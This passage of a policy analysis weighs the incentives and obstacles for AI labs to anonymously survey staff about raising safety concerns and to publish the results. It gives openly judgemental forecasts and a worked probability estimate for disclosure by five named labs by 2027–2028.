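Recruitment is probably the best commercial reason to publish survey results. A good result from an independent survey could persuade a researcher with offers from several labs. The lab with the best score benefits most. Suppose three labs score 80%, 65% and 50%, and recruits know only the average, 65%. The first lab gains by publishing. Recruits then expect the other two to average 57.5%, so the second gains by publishing too. Recruits can then work out the third lab's score even if it doesn't publish.

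Competition for recruits may easily fail to make labs publish survey results. Recruits can't tell whether a lab that publishes nothing had a bad result or never ran a survey. They also can't compare results if every lab writes its own questions, and the first lab to publish risks a headline about, say, the 20% of staff who didn't agree that it values criticism. A shared survey would solve some of these problems, but the labs that expect to score worst would have the least reason to join.

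A scandal can speed up disclosure but isn't necessary for it. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the row over its exit agreements, but Transformer quotes AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, as welcoming Anthropic's decision to publish its own without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. Koch also argues that good internal reporting systems reduce misconduct and help companies find risks early. A lab would get these benefits even if it never published a figure.

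### Reasons to avoid it

Litigation may be the most serious obstacle. If a survey found that 30% of safety staff feared retaliation, a researcher who sued over her dismissal could use the result as evidence. Executives who had seen it would also find it hard to claim they didn't know about the problem. A lab may therefore prefer not to run such a survey, even if the public would benefit from it, because its lawyers are responsible for protecting the company.

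A confidential result can also leak, as Boeing's 2016 survey did when someone gave it to Congress. Lab executives have to assume the same could happen to them, so even level 1 carries some of the risk of level 4.

Some executives may object to any such measurement. Transformer describes a fear that encouraging whistleblowers would make companies unmanageable or help staff release trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets has little force here, because a survey that reports only percentages reveals no technical secrets. The concern about manageability has more, though less if the survey measures whether critics get reasoned answers rather than whether they get their way.

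### Three questions for a forecast

The estimates in this table are judgements, not figures from a forecasting site or a panel of experts. "The five labs" are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Question | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will any of the five labs confirm that it anonymously surveys staff about whether they can raise safety concerns? | 31 December 2027 | 40% |
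| Will any of them publish the result as a percentage? | 31 December 2027 | 12% |
| Will an outside body publish results from a shared survey carried out with the cooperation of at least three of them? | 31 December 2028 | 7% |

For the first question, a statement in a company document or a named answer to an outside questionnaire counts, but a leak or a former employee's account doesn't. For the second, the lab must publish the wording, the percentage who agree, the number of people invited and the number who replied. The survey must cover at least all of the lab's research staff. For the third, the labs must supply their staff lists, the outside body must hold the answers, and at least five core questions must be identical. Combined results for the labs are enough.

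The 40% starts from a simple rule. If something hasn't happened in the T months since it became a realistic possibility, and nothing else is known about how often such things happen, the chance that it happens in the next t months is about

t / (T + t)

The Code came out 17 months ago and the deadline is about 13 months away, so the rule gives 13/30, or 43%. It would give the same 43% for publishing a result, which is harder than confirming that a survey exists, so the second question needs a different method.

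### A worked estimate

Several steps have to happen before a lab publishes a result that meets the criteria. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lab asks staff the question in time | 0.8 |
| The result is good enough that executives would be willing to show it | 0.5 |
| They decide to publish a percentage | 0.15 |
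| They include the wording and the response figures | 0.6 |

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.036, or 3.6% for one lab. If the five labs decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.036)⁵, or about 17%.

The labs probably won't decide independently, because the same law or scandal could push all of them to publish. Suppose that labs publish only after such an event, that the event has a 10% chance of happening, and that each lab then has a 36% chance of publishing. Each lab's overall chance is still 3.6%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls to about 9%. The 12% in the table lies between this figure and the one for independent decisions.

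The third step matters most because it is the least certain. Doubling it from 0.15 to 0.3 would raise the figure for independent labs from 17% to 31%. A rule requiring every lab to run a survey would raise the first step from 0.8 to 1, but the total only to 21%. Lawmakers who want the public to see the results would have to require publication as well.

The history of other industries suggests a 4–10% chance that labs will adopt the shared survey, after correcting for industries that never adopted one. The table uses the midpoint, 7%. That could be too low if the investigations into the 2026 incidents lead labs to look for a joint response, as nuclear operators and banks did after their own crises.

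### Events that should change the estimates

If the AI Office requested evidence on Measure 8.3, labs would be more likely to survey their staff, but the request would have less effect on whether they publish the results, because they could answer confidentially. A review of the Code in 2027 would have a greater effect if it required the survey, which is now only an example, and required signatories to publish the results. New York's new office could have a similar effect by making rules.

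Federal law could remove some of this pressure. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without replacing the duty to follow a published framework, a lab's promise to survey staff would lose much of its legal force in the United States. A federal law that kept the duty and added whistleblower protection would increase the pressure.

A court case could sharply reduce the chance of publication. If a dismissed researcher used a lab's own survey to win a large award, other labs' lawyers would notice. If this lowered the third step from 0.15 to 0.05, the figure for independent labs would fall from 17% to about 6%. Some labs might also stop asking the question.

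Outsiders could also, with little effort, make labs more likely to confirm that they run such surveys. The Future of Life Institute could ask every company in its next Index whether it surveys staff about raising concerns, who sees the result and what share agreed. A yes from one named lab would settle whether any lab runs such a survey, though a refusal to answer wouldn't prove that a lab has none. AIWI's promised report could also prompt disclosure, because a lab that thinks the report makes it look worse than it is may respond with its own figures.
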